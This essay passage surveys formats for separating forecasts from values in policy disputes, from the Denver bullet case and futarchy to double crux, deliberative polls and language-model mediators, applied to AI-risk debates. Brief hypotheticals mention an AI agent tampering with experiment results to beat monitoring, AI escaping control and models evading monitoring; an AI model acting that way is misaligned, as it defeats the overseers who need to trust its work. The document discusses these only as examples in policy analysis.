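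Asking people for forecasts before they discuss policy might not keep their values out of the forecasts. If they adjust their forecasts to suit a policy they expect to discuss later, the results will look impartial but be biased. Organisers could test for this by telling a random half of the forecasters that a forecast above 5% will lead to a ban on large training runs, and the other half that it will lead only to more safety tests. They would have to ask about an event that neither policy could affect, such as what an existing model will score on a test next month. If the two halves still gave different forecasts, the format would have failed to keep their values out.

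## Procedures that give forecasts and values to different people

If organisers can't stop forecasters from thinking about policy, they can give the policy question to other people. This division of labour has been tried or proposed for decisions about police ammunition, power lines and toxic chemicals, for whole governments, and more recently for AI.

### How to judge a format

These questions apply to any structured format:

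1. Does it sort claims reliably? Two moderators who separately labelled the same remarks as empirical or evaluative should mostly agree.
2. Who decides the sorting, and can participants challenge it? Someone who can rule a remark out of order has power over the result.
3. Does it clarify the disagreement, narrow it, or both? The Forecasting Research Institute's study clarified a great deal and narrowed very little.
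4. What does it cost? The median sceptic in that study gave it 80 hours, which few ministers could spare.
5. What is the evidence that it works? The best evidence would be a comparison with similar people who argued without it.

Narrowing is a poor measure of success by itself, because a panel can achieve it by inviting only people who already agree.

### The Denver police bullet

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. The police said the old bullets too often left an armed person able to fire back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow-points caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, but the public hearings did not resolve the dispute.

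The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science* in 1976, thought that people were doing each other's jobs. Politicians and campaigners were judging the ballistics of particular bullets, while ballistics experts were judging what the police ought to be able to do to people. They reorganised the work:

1. Officials and citizens said what mattered to them in a bullet. They named its power to stop someone from firing back, the injury it causes, and the threat to bystanders.
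2. They then judged how much each of these should count, without discussing any real bullet.
3. Experts rated real bullets on the same three effects, without saying which bullet was best.
4. A formula multiplied each rating by its weight and added up the results.

The officials and citizens couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal weights. The invented scores below show how the formula works. Higher is better in every column, so a high injury score means less injury.

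| Bullet | Stopping | Injury | Bystanders | Equal weights | 60% on stopping | 20% on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 50 | 50 | 43 | 38 | 46 |
| Police choice | 80 | 30 | 35 | 48 | 61 | 42 |
| Alternative | 65 | 60 | 60 | 62 | 63 | 61 |

The alternative ranks first under all three sets of weights, so people with quite different values can accept it. Only someone who gave stopping about two-thirds or more of the weight would choose the police's bullet.

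Robyn Dawes retells a similar case from Denver in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). The formula picked out a bullet that was better at stopping people than the one in use, and less likely to injure them or endanger bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

The case was easy because the new bullet was better than the old one in all three respects, so nobody who cared about those effects had to give anything up by switching. The experts could also test bullets as often as they liked, and nobody in the dispute questioned whether the police should carry guns at all.

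Dawes reports that the injury and bystander ratings rose and fell almost together, because both depended largely on how deeply a bullet penetrates. With equal weights, penetration therefore counted nearly twice. If someone had merged the two ratings at the start, equal weighting would have given stopping effectiveness half the weight instead of a third. Dawes's main finding, that equal weights predict numerical outcomes surprisingly well, doesn't justify using them in Denver, because the weights there expressed what people wanted and there was no outcome to predict.

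Hammond continued to argue for this division of labour in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge: Separating Truth from Justice* (Hammond, Harvey and Hastie, 1992), which blamed the poor use of science in policy partly on neglect of available methods for coping with uncertain judgements. But the bullet case is a single success without a comparison group, and the formula works only when experts roughly agree. If Ada and Ben rated AI policies by the risk of catastrophe, their ratings could differ by a factor of 170, and the four steps include no rule for choosing between them.

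### The science court

In 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed a way to choose between experts. His "science court" would hear only questions of fact. Each side would submit the findings it wanted the court to make. Findings that the other side accepted would stand, and advocates from each side would argue about the rest before a panel of judges, who would be impartial scientists from neighbouring fields. The court might find that a power station would cause two extra cancers a year, but politicians would decide whether that was acceptable.

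A presidential advisory group recommended an experiment with a science court in 1976, and the governor of Minnesota soon proposed one for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. The farmers whose land the line would cross were worried about its health effects, but they also wanted to argue about whether it was needed and whether it was fair to put it there. The sides never agreed on terms, so there was no hearing. Kantrowitz later helped run smaller trials on missile defence at Dartmouth College. *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public* (Kantrowitz, 1993) covers 26 years of ideas about the court and efforts to get a major public test.

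Critics called the court naive about facts and authoritarian in its use of experts. Its judges would have to decide how much evidence is enough, which involves inductive risk, and a formal verdict could make a doubtful finding look settled. Supporters can reply that the separation doesn't have to be perfect, because the court only has to exclude the values on which the sides differ. If both sides think cancer is bad, that value can influence how the judges describe a tumour without doing harm.

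This is a good reply to objections about how a court would answer its questions, but the farmers objected to which questions it would ask. Martin (1977), in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, defended Kantrowitz's version and suggested refinements, but ended by asking whether the court was worth the trouble.

For AI, the exchange of proposed findings looks more useful than the judges' verdict, because it takes little effort and would quickly show which facts both sides accept. Judges could reasonably rule on whether a safety test detects hidden aims in today's models. They would have more trouble ruling on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, because they would have only the same arguments that have left well-informed forecasters in wide disagreement.

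### Risk assessment and risk management

In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, recommended that regulators distinguish risk assessment from risk management when they set limits on chemicals. Assessors would estimate the risk by asking whether a substance is harmful, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of it people are exposed to. Managers would decide what to do about the risk, taking account of costs, politics and what is technically possible.

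The committee didn't want to put assessors and managers in separate organisations, because they need to talk to each other. It also admitted that assessors make choices that evidence can't settle, such as how to use results from rats given a high dose to estimate the danger of a low one. It wanted agencies to write guidelines for these choices in advance. Guidelines don't remove the value judgement, but they stop an assessor from changing it whenever another answer would be convenient.

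In 1996 another of the Council's committees revised this scheme in *Understanding Risk*. Its main point was that values enter before the assessment, when someone decides what to assess. American coal mining between 1950 and 1970 is a standard example. Accidental deaths fell per tonne of coal but rose slightly per miner, so whether mining became safer depends on which rate one uses. Similarly, an AI company could halve the number of harmful answers per million conversations while its conversations tripled, and the total would still rise by half.

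The 1996 committee therefore wanted scientists, officials and the people affected to frame the problem together, and then to alternate between analysis and discussion. The Minnesota farmers had asked for much the same. This process is slower than the 1983 scheme, and it requires someone to decide who counts as affected. For superintelligence, that group is everybody, rather than the few hundred people who live near a power line. American agencies widely adopted the 1983 vocabulary, which shows that they could work with it, though not that it improved their decisions.

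### Futarchy

In *Futarchy*, Robin Hanson (2000) proposed a form of government in which people "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which officials would calculate after the fact. Market speculators would bet on which policies would raise it.

Each proposed policy would have two markets in which traders buy and sell an asset that pays according to future welfare. Trades in the first market would stand only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the second only if it doesn't. Otherwise, the market would cancel the trades and return the money. If the asset trades at 72 in the first market and 70 in the second, traders expect the policy to help, and the government would adopt it.

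Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* rests its case on three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they don't gather the information people have, that betting markets gather it better than any other known method, and that it isn't very hard to tell afterwards whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable. The third assumption may hold for tax policy, but it fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to judge the outcome.

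Traders' incentives fail for the same reason. Suppose welfare will be 100 if a government bans superintelligence. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance of extinction, which scores zero, and an 80% chance that welfare will be 120. The expected score without the ban is 0.8 × 120 = 96, so the ban is better. But traders can spend their winnings only if they survive, and whenever they survive the asset pays 120, so they will bid close to 120 and market prices will favor building superintelligence. Hanson has elsewhere suggested betting with tickets to a refuge, which would be more valuable if a disaster were likely. That could work for a pandemic, but not for a disaster that reaches the refuge.

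Rare events are hard for markets to price even if people survive them. Few traders would tie up money until 2100 to correct a price from 0.12% to 0.04%, although that difference can decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. Too few catastrophes would also have occurred to show whether the prices were accurate.

The two prices can also mislead because they measure what traders expect *if* a government acts, which may differ from what the action causes. For example, if traders think governments might agree to a pause only after AI had done something terrifying, they would expect lower welfare with a pause than without one, even if the pause itself would help.

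The economist Tyler Cowen expects futarchy to fail because he doubts that people can easily separate their values from their beliefs. The vote on values would also have to settle unusually difficult questions, such as whether the happiness of AI successors counts towards national welfare, on which Richard Sutton and the median voter would probably disagree. Some blockchain projects have used versions of futarchy to make decisions, but those decisions are little evidence of how it would work for a government facing an event that happens at most once.

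A more modest use of markets avoids these objections. Markets could forecast events that will happen soon and that bettors would survive, such as whether a model will pass a test for dangerous abilities, and legislators could decide how to respond to the forecasts.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to assess the evidence on AI for policymakers. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. Over 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio, who argued in Toronto that AI is an existential threat, chairs the report, but Sayash Kapoor was among the writers and Arvind Narayanan among the senior advisers.

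The division of labour is close to the one from 1983. The writers synthesise evidence but don't recommend specific policies, and governments decide what to do. The writers say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Some readers mistook the report's descriptions of options for recommendations. The International Institute for Sustainable Development titled its summary *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026) and wrote that the report "calls for" strengthening critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues had written only that measures for making society more resilient "include" this. The mistake is understandable, since they also wrote that such measures play an important role.

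Bengio and colleagues handle disagreement by describing the range of expert opinion. On loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, they report that some experts find the scenarios implausible and others think extinction is a plausible result. They trace the disagreement to different empirical expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it.

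Their own account shows that this diagnosis is incomplete. They say the worried experts think loss of control is "sufficiently likely" to "merit attention" given how severe it could be. Two experts could both put the probability at 1% and disagree about whether that merits attention. They also don't say how many experts hold each view or what probability "plausible" stands for, so a minister can't tell whether the doubters are half the field or a handful. Their statement that AI progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically is hard to fault but of limited use, for the reason Ward and Creel gave about hedging. The edition does add capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. The same could be done for the risks, by asking each contributor for a probability and publishing the spread.

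Other sentences mix kinds of claim in ways that a reader could easily overlook:

| Statement about AI | Empirical part | Evaluative part |
|---|---|---|
| Current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control | All of it | None |
| Techniques for reducing failures fall short of "the level required in many high-stakes settings" | How often systems fail | How often they may fail |
| Managing loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation" | How long preparation takes | Whether the danger justifies starting now |

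The largest evaluative choice is what to leave out. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, though it still covers jobs and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues explain that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientists understand least, and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, deal with the broader harms. Both reasons are sensible, but someone in the AI ethics camp could reply that ministers have limited time, and that the writers have decided which harms ministers will read about. The 1996 committee would have wanted people affected by those harms to help make that decision. Civil society organisations reviewed drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

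An annual assessment also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and reported that the length of task AI agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, METR had estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

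### Sarewitz's objection

Bengio and colleagues hope that a shared understanding of the evidence will help governments decide. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argued that more evidence often makes deciding harder. Nature is so complicated that honest scientists can find sound facts to support almost any side, a condition he called an "excess of objectivity". People can then argue about the science without having to defend the values that made them choose those facts.

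He thought that scientists' disciplines add to the problem. Oceanographers planned to measure global warming by sending sound through the ocean, and biologists feared that the noise would harm whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took this as a reason to go ahead, while the biologists took it as a reason for caution. More research on the whales might have helped, but the two groups also wanted to protect different things.

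His most striking example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the American government wanted to bury nuclear waste. The site's safety depended partly on how fast water seeps through the rock:

| Period | Estimated flow (mm a year) |
|---|---|
| Early 1980s, first field studies | 4 to 10 |
| The next decade or so | 0.1 to 1 |
| After researchers sampled rock from a tunnel | 1 to 30 |

Researchers found traces of fallout from nuclear tests in the tunnel, 300 metres down, so some water had reached it in under 50 years. After two decades of research, the uncertainty was greater than at the start. In 2002 President Bush let the project go ahead anyway, which Sarewitz attributes to the Republicans' control of national politics.

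Sarewitz proposes that people settle their goals first and then commission research to serve them. When a controversy is stuck, he suggests a "quiet period" for scientific debate, during which anyone who makes a scientific claim in public must also state their relevant values and interests. Politicians could then no longer excuse inaction by saying they are waiting for more research.

Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, agreed with much of Sarewitz's diagnosis but thought his remedy undermined it. If values run through science, then setting scientific debate aside for a quiet period while people discuss their values restores the boundary he had attacked. They would rather have scientists openly discuss the assumptions and limits of their own work. The criticism is fair, though Sarewitz's rule about declaring values partly does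 what they want.

A better reply starts from his own example. The department responsible for developing the Yucca Mountain site sponsored the research that produced the narrow range. Outside reviewers pushed for the tunnel, which showed that the earlier confidence was unjustified. The later research made the decision harder, but a government about to bury nuclear waste ought to know that its estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The lesson may be to have rivals check each other's research earlier, rather than do less of it.

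Facts have also helped to settle some controversies. Sarewitz concedes that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most obvious candidate for such a case. But he argues that the science was unusually simple, that diplomats were ready to act before it was complete, and that the chemical company DuPont had invented substitutes. This suggests that evidence does most to settle a controversy when it is easy to act on. A safety test might be easy to introduce, but few people expect a worldwide ban on superintelligence to be.

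Whether his advice suits a dispute about AI depends on the result of the swap test. Patel accepted Sutton's whole argument that succession is coming and still didn't welcome succession, so the two of them would lose very little from a quiet period. If Ada and Ben both put L at 100, they have no conflict of values to bring into the open, and a quiet period would only delay the evidence that might lead them to the same policy.

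## Formats for discussion between opponents

Two people who disagree can also separate their forecasts from their values without handing either to somebody else. Several formats are meant to help with this, and the previous section's questions about sorting, power, cost and evidence apply to these formats too.

### Double crux

CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is an American nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. It developed a technique for finding a double crux, a question on which two people disagree and whose answer could change both their minds. The steps are roughly these:

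1. Agree on a precise version of the disagreement, with numbers and a specific case.
2. Separately list what would change your own mind.
3. Compare the lists and look for a question that is on both.
4. Imagine each possible answer, and check that you really would change your mind.
5. Repeat with the new question until you reach one that somebody can investigate.

Suppose Ben wants an AI company to let its agents run experiments unsupervised next year, and Ada doesn't. They discover that both views depend on whether the company's monitoring software would catch an agent that tampered with the results. If the software catches nearly every attempt in a test, Ada will agree to the plan, and if it misses many, Ben will drop the plan. CFAR would call this a success before anyone runs the test, because Ada and Ben now agree on what each result would mean.

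There is little evidence that double crux works. Sabien writes in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, that it "has yet to receive formal study". In an informal comparison at one workshop, people who learned double crux resolved disagreements noticeably better than people who had discussed how conversations go wrong. But only the first group had learned to turn a disagreement into concrete predictions, which may have made the difference. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the idea for two language models, each of which looks for the disputed premise and may adopt the other's answer. In the debates it uses for comparison, neither model can concede, so every debate ends in disagreement.

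Double cruxes may also be rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's study was in effect an eight-week search for them, and even its best question would have narrowed the typical gap only slightly. Many people hold a view for many reasons, none of them decisive. Ada can test a supposed crux by comparing her confidence in it with her confidence in her forecast. If she would abandon the forecast on learning that the crux was false, she can't consistently be more confident in the forecast than in the crux. So if she is 90% sure of the forecast and 60% sure of the supposed crux, it is a good reason for her forecast but not a crux.

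Double crux has a more serious weakness as a way to separate facts from values. CFAR advises people to discuss what they could observe rather than "what's good or bad". Sabien reasons that when two moral, intelligent people disagree, their underlying beliefs must differ. That overlooks what Stevenson called disagreement in attitude. Richard Sutton and Dwarkesh Patel could spend hours looking for a factual crux about AI succession and find one that neither cares about. They would do better to allow evaluative cruxes, such as whether it matters that the successors are human.

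### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, turns his test for verbal disputes into a procedure that he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word on which the two sides still disagree, and which is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, argue about that instead. If it contains another doubtful word, ban that word too.
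4. If there isn't one, the dispute was probably only about the word.

When opponents may be using a word differently, they can replace it with numbered versions, one for each meaning. Suppose Ada says that AGI has arrived and Ben says it hasn't. Ada means a system that beats experts on most tests (AGI₁), and Ben means one that could do almost any office job for a year without help (AGI₂). They may agree that AGI₁ exists and AGI₂ doesn't, in which case they disagree only about the word. Or they may find a disagreement much more worth discussing, such as Ada expecting AGI₂ within two years and Ben expecting it in thirty.

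Chalmers supports the method with worked examples, mostly from philosophy. They show that it can clarify a dispute, but not how often it does so among people with money or reputations at stake. The joint essay of November 2025 is modest evidence that the method can help in debates about AI, because defining "strong AGI" helped its writers state what they agreed on.

The method can go wrong when the disputed word is a moral one. If a moderator bans "wrong", and then "unjust" and "unacceptable", the speakers may have no words left in which to disagree. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and warns that it doesn't show that the dispute is merely verbal. A moderator who assumes it does may dismiss a fundamental disagreement about values as a quibble over words.

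### Labelled argument maps

An argument map is a diagram with a conclusion at the top and the premises that support it underneath. To use one for this purpose, the two sides write the map together, label each premise by kind, and mark the premises they reject. A map of an argument about publishing a model's weights (the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy) might begin like this:

- The company should not publish the weights (prescriptive).
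  - Within two years, someone would use them to help make a pathogen (forecast).
    - The company can't remove the model's knowledge of virology (present fact).
  - This danger outweighs the benefit to researchers (evaluative).

The most important premise is often one that nobody has stated. *The Enthymeme Buster* (Gilbert, 1991) describes a way to find it by guessing the missing premise, thinking of a counterexample, and seeing how the speaker reacts. Suppose a campaigner argues that nobody should build superintelligence because it could kill everyone. The missing premise might be that nobody should build anything that could kill everyone. A possible counterexample is a rocket that can push an asteroid away from the Earth, because it could also push one towards the Earth. If the campaigner would ban the rocket too, the guess was right. If not, the real premise probably concerns how likely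 the disaster is or what the machine is for, and should replace the guess on the map.

In 2018, Simon Cullen and colleagues reported that Princeton students who spent a seminar mapping philosophical arguments improved more on logical reasoning questions than other students did. This is evidence that mapping helps people analyse arguments, but not that it helps opponents understand each other. There are also maps of the AI debate, such as the diagram of hypotheses about AI alignment that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in 2019. But that diagram mostly connects empirical claims, so it can't show where people's values differ.

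Maps quickly become unwieldy because an opponent can challenge every box. They also don't show how much each reason matters. If Ben has eight weak reasons and Ada has one decisive reason, Ben's side of the map will look stronger. Labels are hardest to apply to thick terms. "The model is unsafe" needs two boxes, one for how much the model would help an attacker and another for how much help is too much. The company and its critics may each want to write the second box.

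### The ideological Turing test

In an ideological Turing test, each side writes the other's case, and opponents judge these imitations alongside genuine statements without knowing who wrote which. A writer passes if the judges find the imitation about as convincing as the genuine statements. A sceptic about AI risk would probably pass with "I worry because a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off" and fail with "I worry because the machines will come to hate us".

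*Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* found that members of each party could convincingly imitate the other. Americans wrote 100 words on why they belonged to their own party or, pretending, to the other one. 746 readers could then earn a bonus for telling the real statements from the fake ones.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons on each side of a dispute about veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with each reason. A reason written by an opponent of a view passed if people who held the view rated it at least as highly as the average reason written by its supporters.

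| Topic | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|
| Veganism | 71% |
| Brexit | 64% to 66% |
| Covid vaccines | 54% |

The researchers made passing somewhat easier by removing sarcasm. For example, one opponent of vaccine refusal had written that refusers are idiots who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic". Writers who passed were less likely to think their opponents ignorant or immoral, but how much less likely depends on the pass mark. With one pass mark, 70% of people who passed on veganism denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. When Brand and colleagues used the pass mark in the table, the figures were 58% and 56%.

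Arguing for the other side may also change people's attitudes. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 people argued for their own or the opposite side of a political issue, either in writing or in a debate. Arguing for the opposite side reduced hostility, and after about two weeks the reduction had faded for the writers but not for the debaters. In both groups, people's own positions also shifted, and the shift lasted. The reduced hostility is good for civility, but the shift in positions is a reason for caution if the aim is to find out who is right, because being assigned a position is not evidence that it is correct.

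The ideological Turing test requires opponents as judges. The online guide *Ideological Turing Test* cites 25 experiments, published by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley in 2018, in which people got better at judging someone else's view by asking that person, but not by being told to imagine the view. Without such a check, people may exaggerate their opponents' views. *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* describes a 1972 study by Robyn Dawes and colleagues in which doves wrote statements for hawks to endorse. The hawks rejected 16 of the doves' 40 statements as too extreme, but only 11 of 40 written by fellow hawks.

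People can understand their opponents well and still disagree, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, so the usual mistake in testing whether people can describe an opponent's view is to treat passing as progress. The test would be more useful for AI if each person wrote the opponent's forecast, values and policy separately, because someone might describe Yann LeCun's forecast perfectly without knowing how much risk he would accept.

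### Two motions and two votes

A public debate could have one motion on likelihood ("without new restrictions, AI will probably cause a catastrophe this century") and another on policy ("governments should ban superintelligence"). The teams would finish arguing about the likelihood before they turned to the ban, and the audience would vote on both motions before and after the debate. If some speakers welcome AI successors, the second motion could instead be about whether succession would be good.

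Suppose an audience of 100 votes like this:

| | For a ban | Against a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is likely | 40 | 15 |
| Catastrophe is unlikely | 20 | 25 |

A single vote on whether AI is a "threat", like the one in Toronto, would not show that 35 people answered the two questions differently. Two separately counted votes would show little more, because the totals of 55 for the first motion and 60 for the second would be the same if anywhere from 5 to 85 people had split their votes. To identify the people who split, the organisers need both answers on the same ballot.

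It is unclear whether anyone has staged such a debate about AI. The most likely problem is tactical voting, because someone who badly wants a ban has a reason to vote that catastrophe is likely. The teams have the same reason to argue about the ban during the first half.

The Harvard event in March 2026 came fairly close, because the audience answered separate questions about likelihood and priority. It had only one speaker, Nate Soares, who gave a 13-minute talk on why superintelligence threatens humanity. A moderator, Greg Kestin, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares offered the audience of about 180 people seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

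The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because the median jumped from one range to the next. The mean rose by only 6 points, from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 didn't change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The effect depended on how much people said they already knew about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
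|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups had started with similar estimates. Newcomers may have moved most because the arguments were new to them, or because they were less able to spot their flaws. The study had no comparison group that heard an equally good speaker on the other side, so it can't show which explanation is right. The "expert" row consists of ten people who described themselves as experts, and only two of them changed their answer. People also became more confident on average, which may not be a good result, since they spent the hour mainly with one side.

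Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Before the event, 43% of the audience had put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% gave an estimate that low and still agreed about the priority.

### Public deliberation on AI

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which starts with a random sample of the public rather than people who chose to attend. Organisers poll the sample, give everyone balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. A citizens' assembly also selects people by lot, but usually has fewer members, who meet for longer and write recommendations.

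Several deliberative forums have covered AI. In 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one for Meta with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants discussed how chatbots should behave, for example whether they should seem human. In early 2024, Belgium's government convened 60 residents for three weekends to discuss what the European Union should do about AI.

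These forums show that ordinary people can discuss AI policy. They are much weaker evidence of what the public thinks about the largest questions, because whoever pays for a forum usually chooses the topic. Meta's participants could say how chatbots should behave, but nobody asked them whether companies should build superintelligence. The briefing material also influences the outcome, since participants told that the chance of catastrophe is 0.12% will probably make different recommendations from those told it is 20%. An organiser could run a swap test by giving one figure to half the groups and the other figure to the rest, then checking which recommendations both halves make.

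Some organisers begin with values. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop where participants first imagined desirable futures ten years ahead and named the values behind them. The organisers avoided seeking consensus because it can silence minorities. This is a sensible way to find out what people want, but it needs a second stage to assess how likely those futures are.

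### Mediation by language models

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described a mediator that does aim for consensus. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
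2. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. The members criticise the winning statement.
4. The system writes revised statements, and the members choose one.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals.

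The method could easily hide a disagreement about AI risk. If Ada and Ben discussed a ban on superintelligence, the machine might produce the statement "AI offers great benefits and serious risks, and governments should regulate it with care". Both could endorse this even though their forecasts are far apart. Selecting the statement people are most likely to endorse favours vague ones. Human mediators have a similar bias. Garcia, in *Dispute Resolution Without Disputing*, shows that mediation hearings restrict how people may make and deny accusations, which lets them reach agreement without arguing. Those restrictions suit neighbours in a dispute over a fence, but would hinder people who need to argue about whether an AI will escape control.

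A mediator can also influence people by framing the issue. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and their writing and later survey answers moved towards that side. A mediator that summarised every AI dispute as "innovation versus safety" might also shift opinions, and would leave out people who care mainly about who owns the technology. AI companies make most of the models that could mediate, and they have an interest in how these disputes turn out. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) is about using AI agents to gather public views on AI policy at a larger scale, which would make this influence more important.

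Another idea is to have a model name the crux. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this even for their own forecasts. The researchers asked models to predict which factual questions would divide the models' forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 other events, then generated many forecasts and compared them in pairs. The predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would have. For example, when forecasting whether an airline would go bankrupt, a model predicted a dispute about the airline's cash, but the forecasts also differed over its score on a standard measure of bankruptcy risk.

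This suggests that a mediator should compare what Ada and Ben wrote instead of guessing, though it doesn't show that models are bad at predicting where people disagree. A model could more safely draft one list of the empirical claims Ada and Ben dispute and another of the evaluative ones, then let them correct both. Organisers could also give the same opinions to models from rival companies and show participants where the lists differ.

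### A worked example: the dispute over capability limits

At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about how to limit AI's abilities. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a lower score is better. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on such limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December.

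The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was about as unsure of the next fragment of code as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones. At a loss of 0.76, that number falls to about 2.1.

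The table sorts the main claims. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the essay by Altman and Brockman.

| Claim | Speaker | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding | Altman and Brockman | Empirical (cause) |
| It would be better never to build superintelligence than to surrender control of the future | Altman and Brockman | Evaluative |
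| Companies should agree on limits, and prove their safeguards before passing each one | Altman and Brockman | Prescriptive |
| Companies can't compare their scores, because each tests on its own code | Kaplan | Empirical (present fact) |
| If companies cap pretraining, the stage that perplexity measures, they will do more reinforcement learning | Kaplan | Empirical (forecast) |
| That "may be a more dangerous path" | Kaplan | Empirical and evaluative |

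The phrase "smarter than people" also needs defining. Someone who avoids it will have to say whether the limit applies to predicting text, solving mathematical problems or running a company.

Kaplan's claims are objections to the measure. They don't show that Anthropic opposes limits, since someone can reject this measure and still support limits. The complaint about private code is the easiest to address, because the companies could score their models on a common text that none of them has trained on.

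A good candidate for a double crux is whether models with the same loss have similar dangerous abilities even if they have had different amounts of reinforcement learning. If they do, Kaplan should worry much less about a cap on pretraining, and if they don't, Pachocki should stop relying on perplexity alone. In evidence Kaplan has published, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. That supports Kaplan, but it is only one pair of models, and the index measures general ability rather than danger. Outside evaluators could test more pairs for specific dangerous abilities, such as evading monitoring.

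Altman and Brockman could lose this argument and keep most of their position, perhaps by adding a second limit on reinforcement learning. Their proposal depends more on whether people can control a system they can't understand, and the perplexity test is irrelevant to that question.

The remaining question is how much people should give up to stay in control. Suppose the companies had a perfect measure of ability and knew that stopping at a certain limit would keep humans in charge but delay a cure for most cancers by ten years. Altman and Brockman's principle implies they should stop. A cancer patient or someone who welcomes AI successors might disagree without misreading the measurements. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits, and their essay names no government or outside body to oversee them, so whether the patient should have a say is also a question of values.
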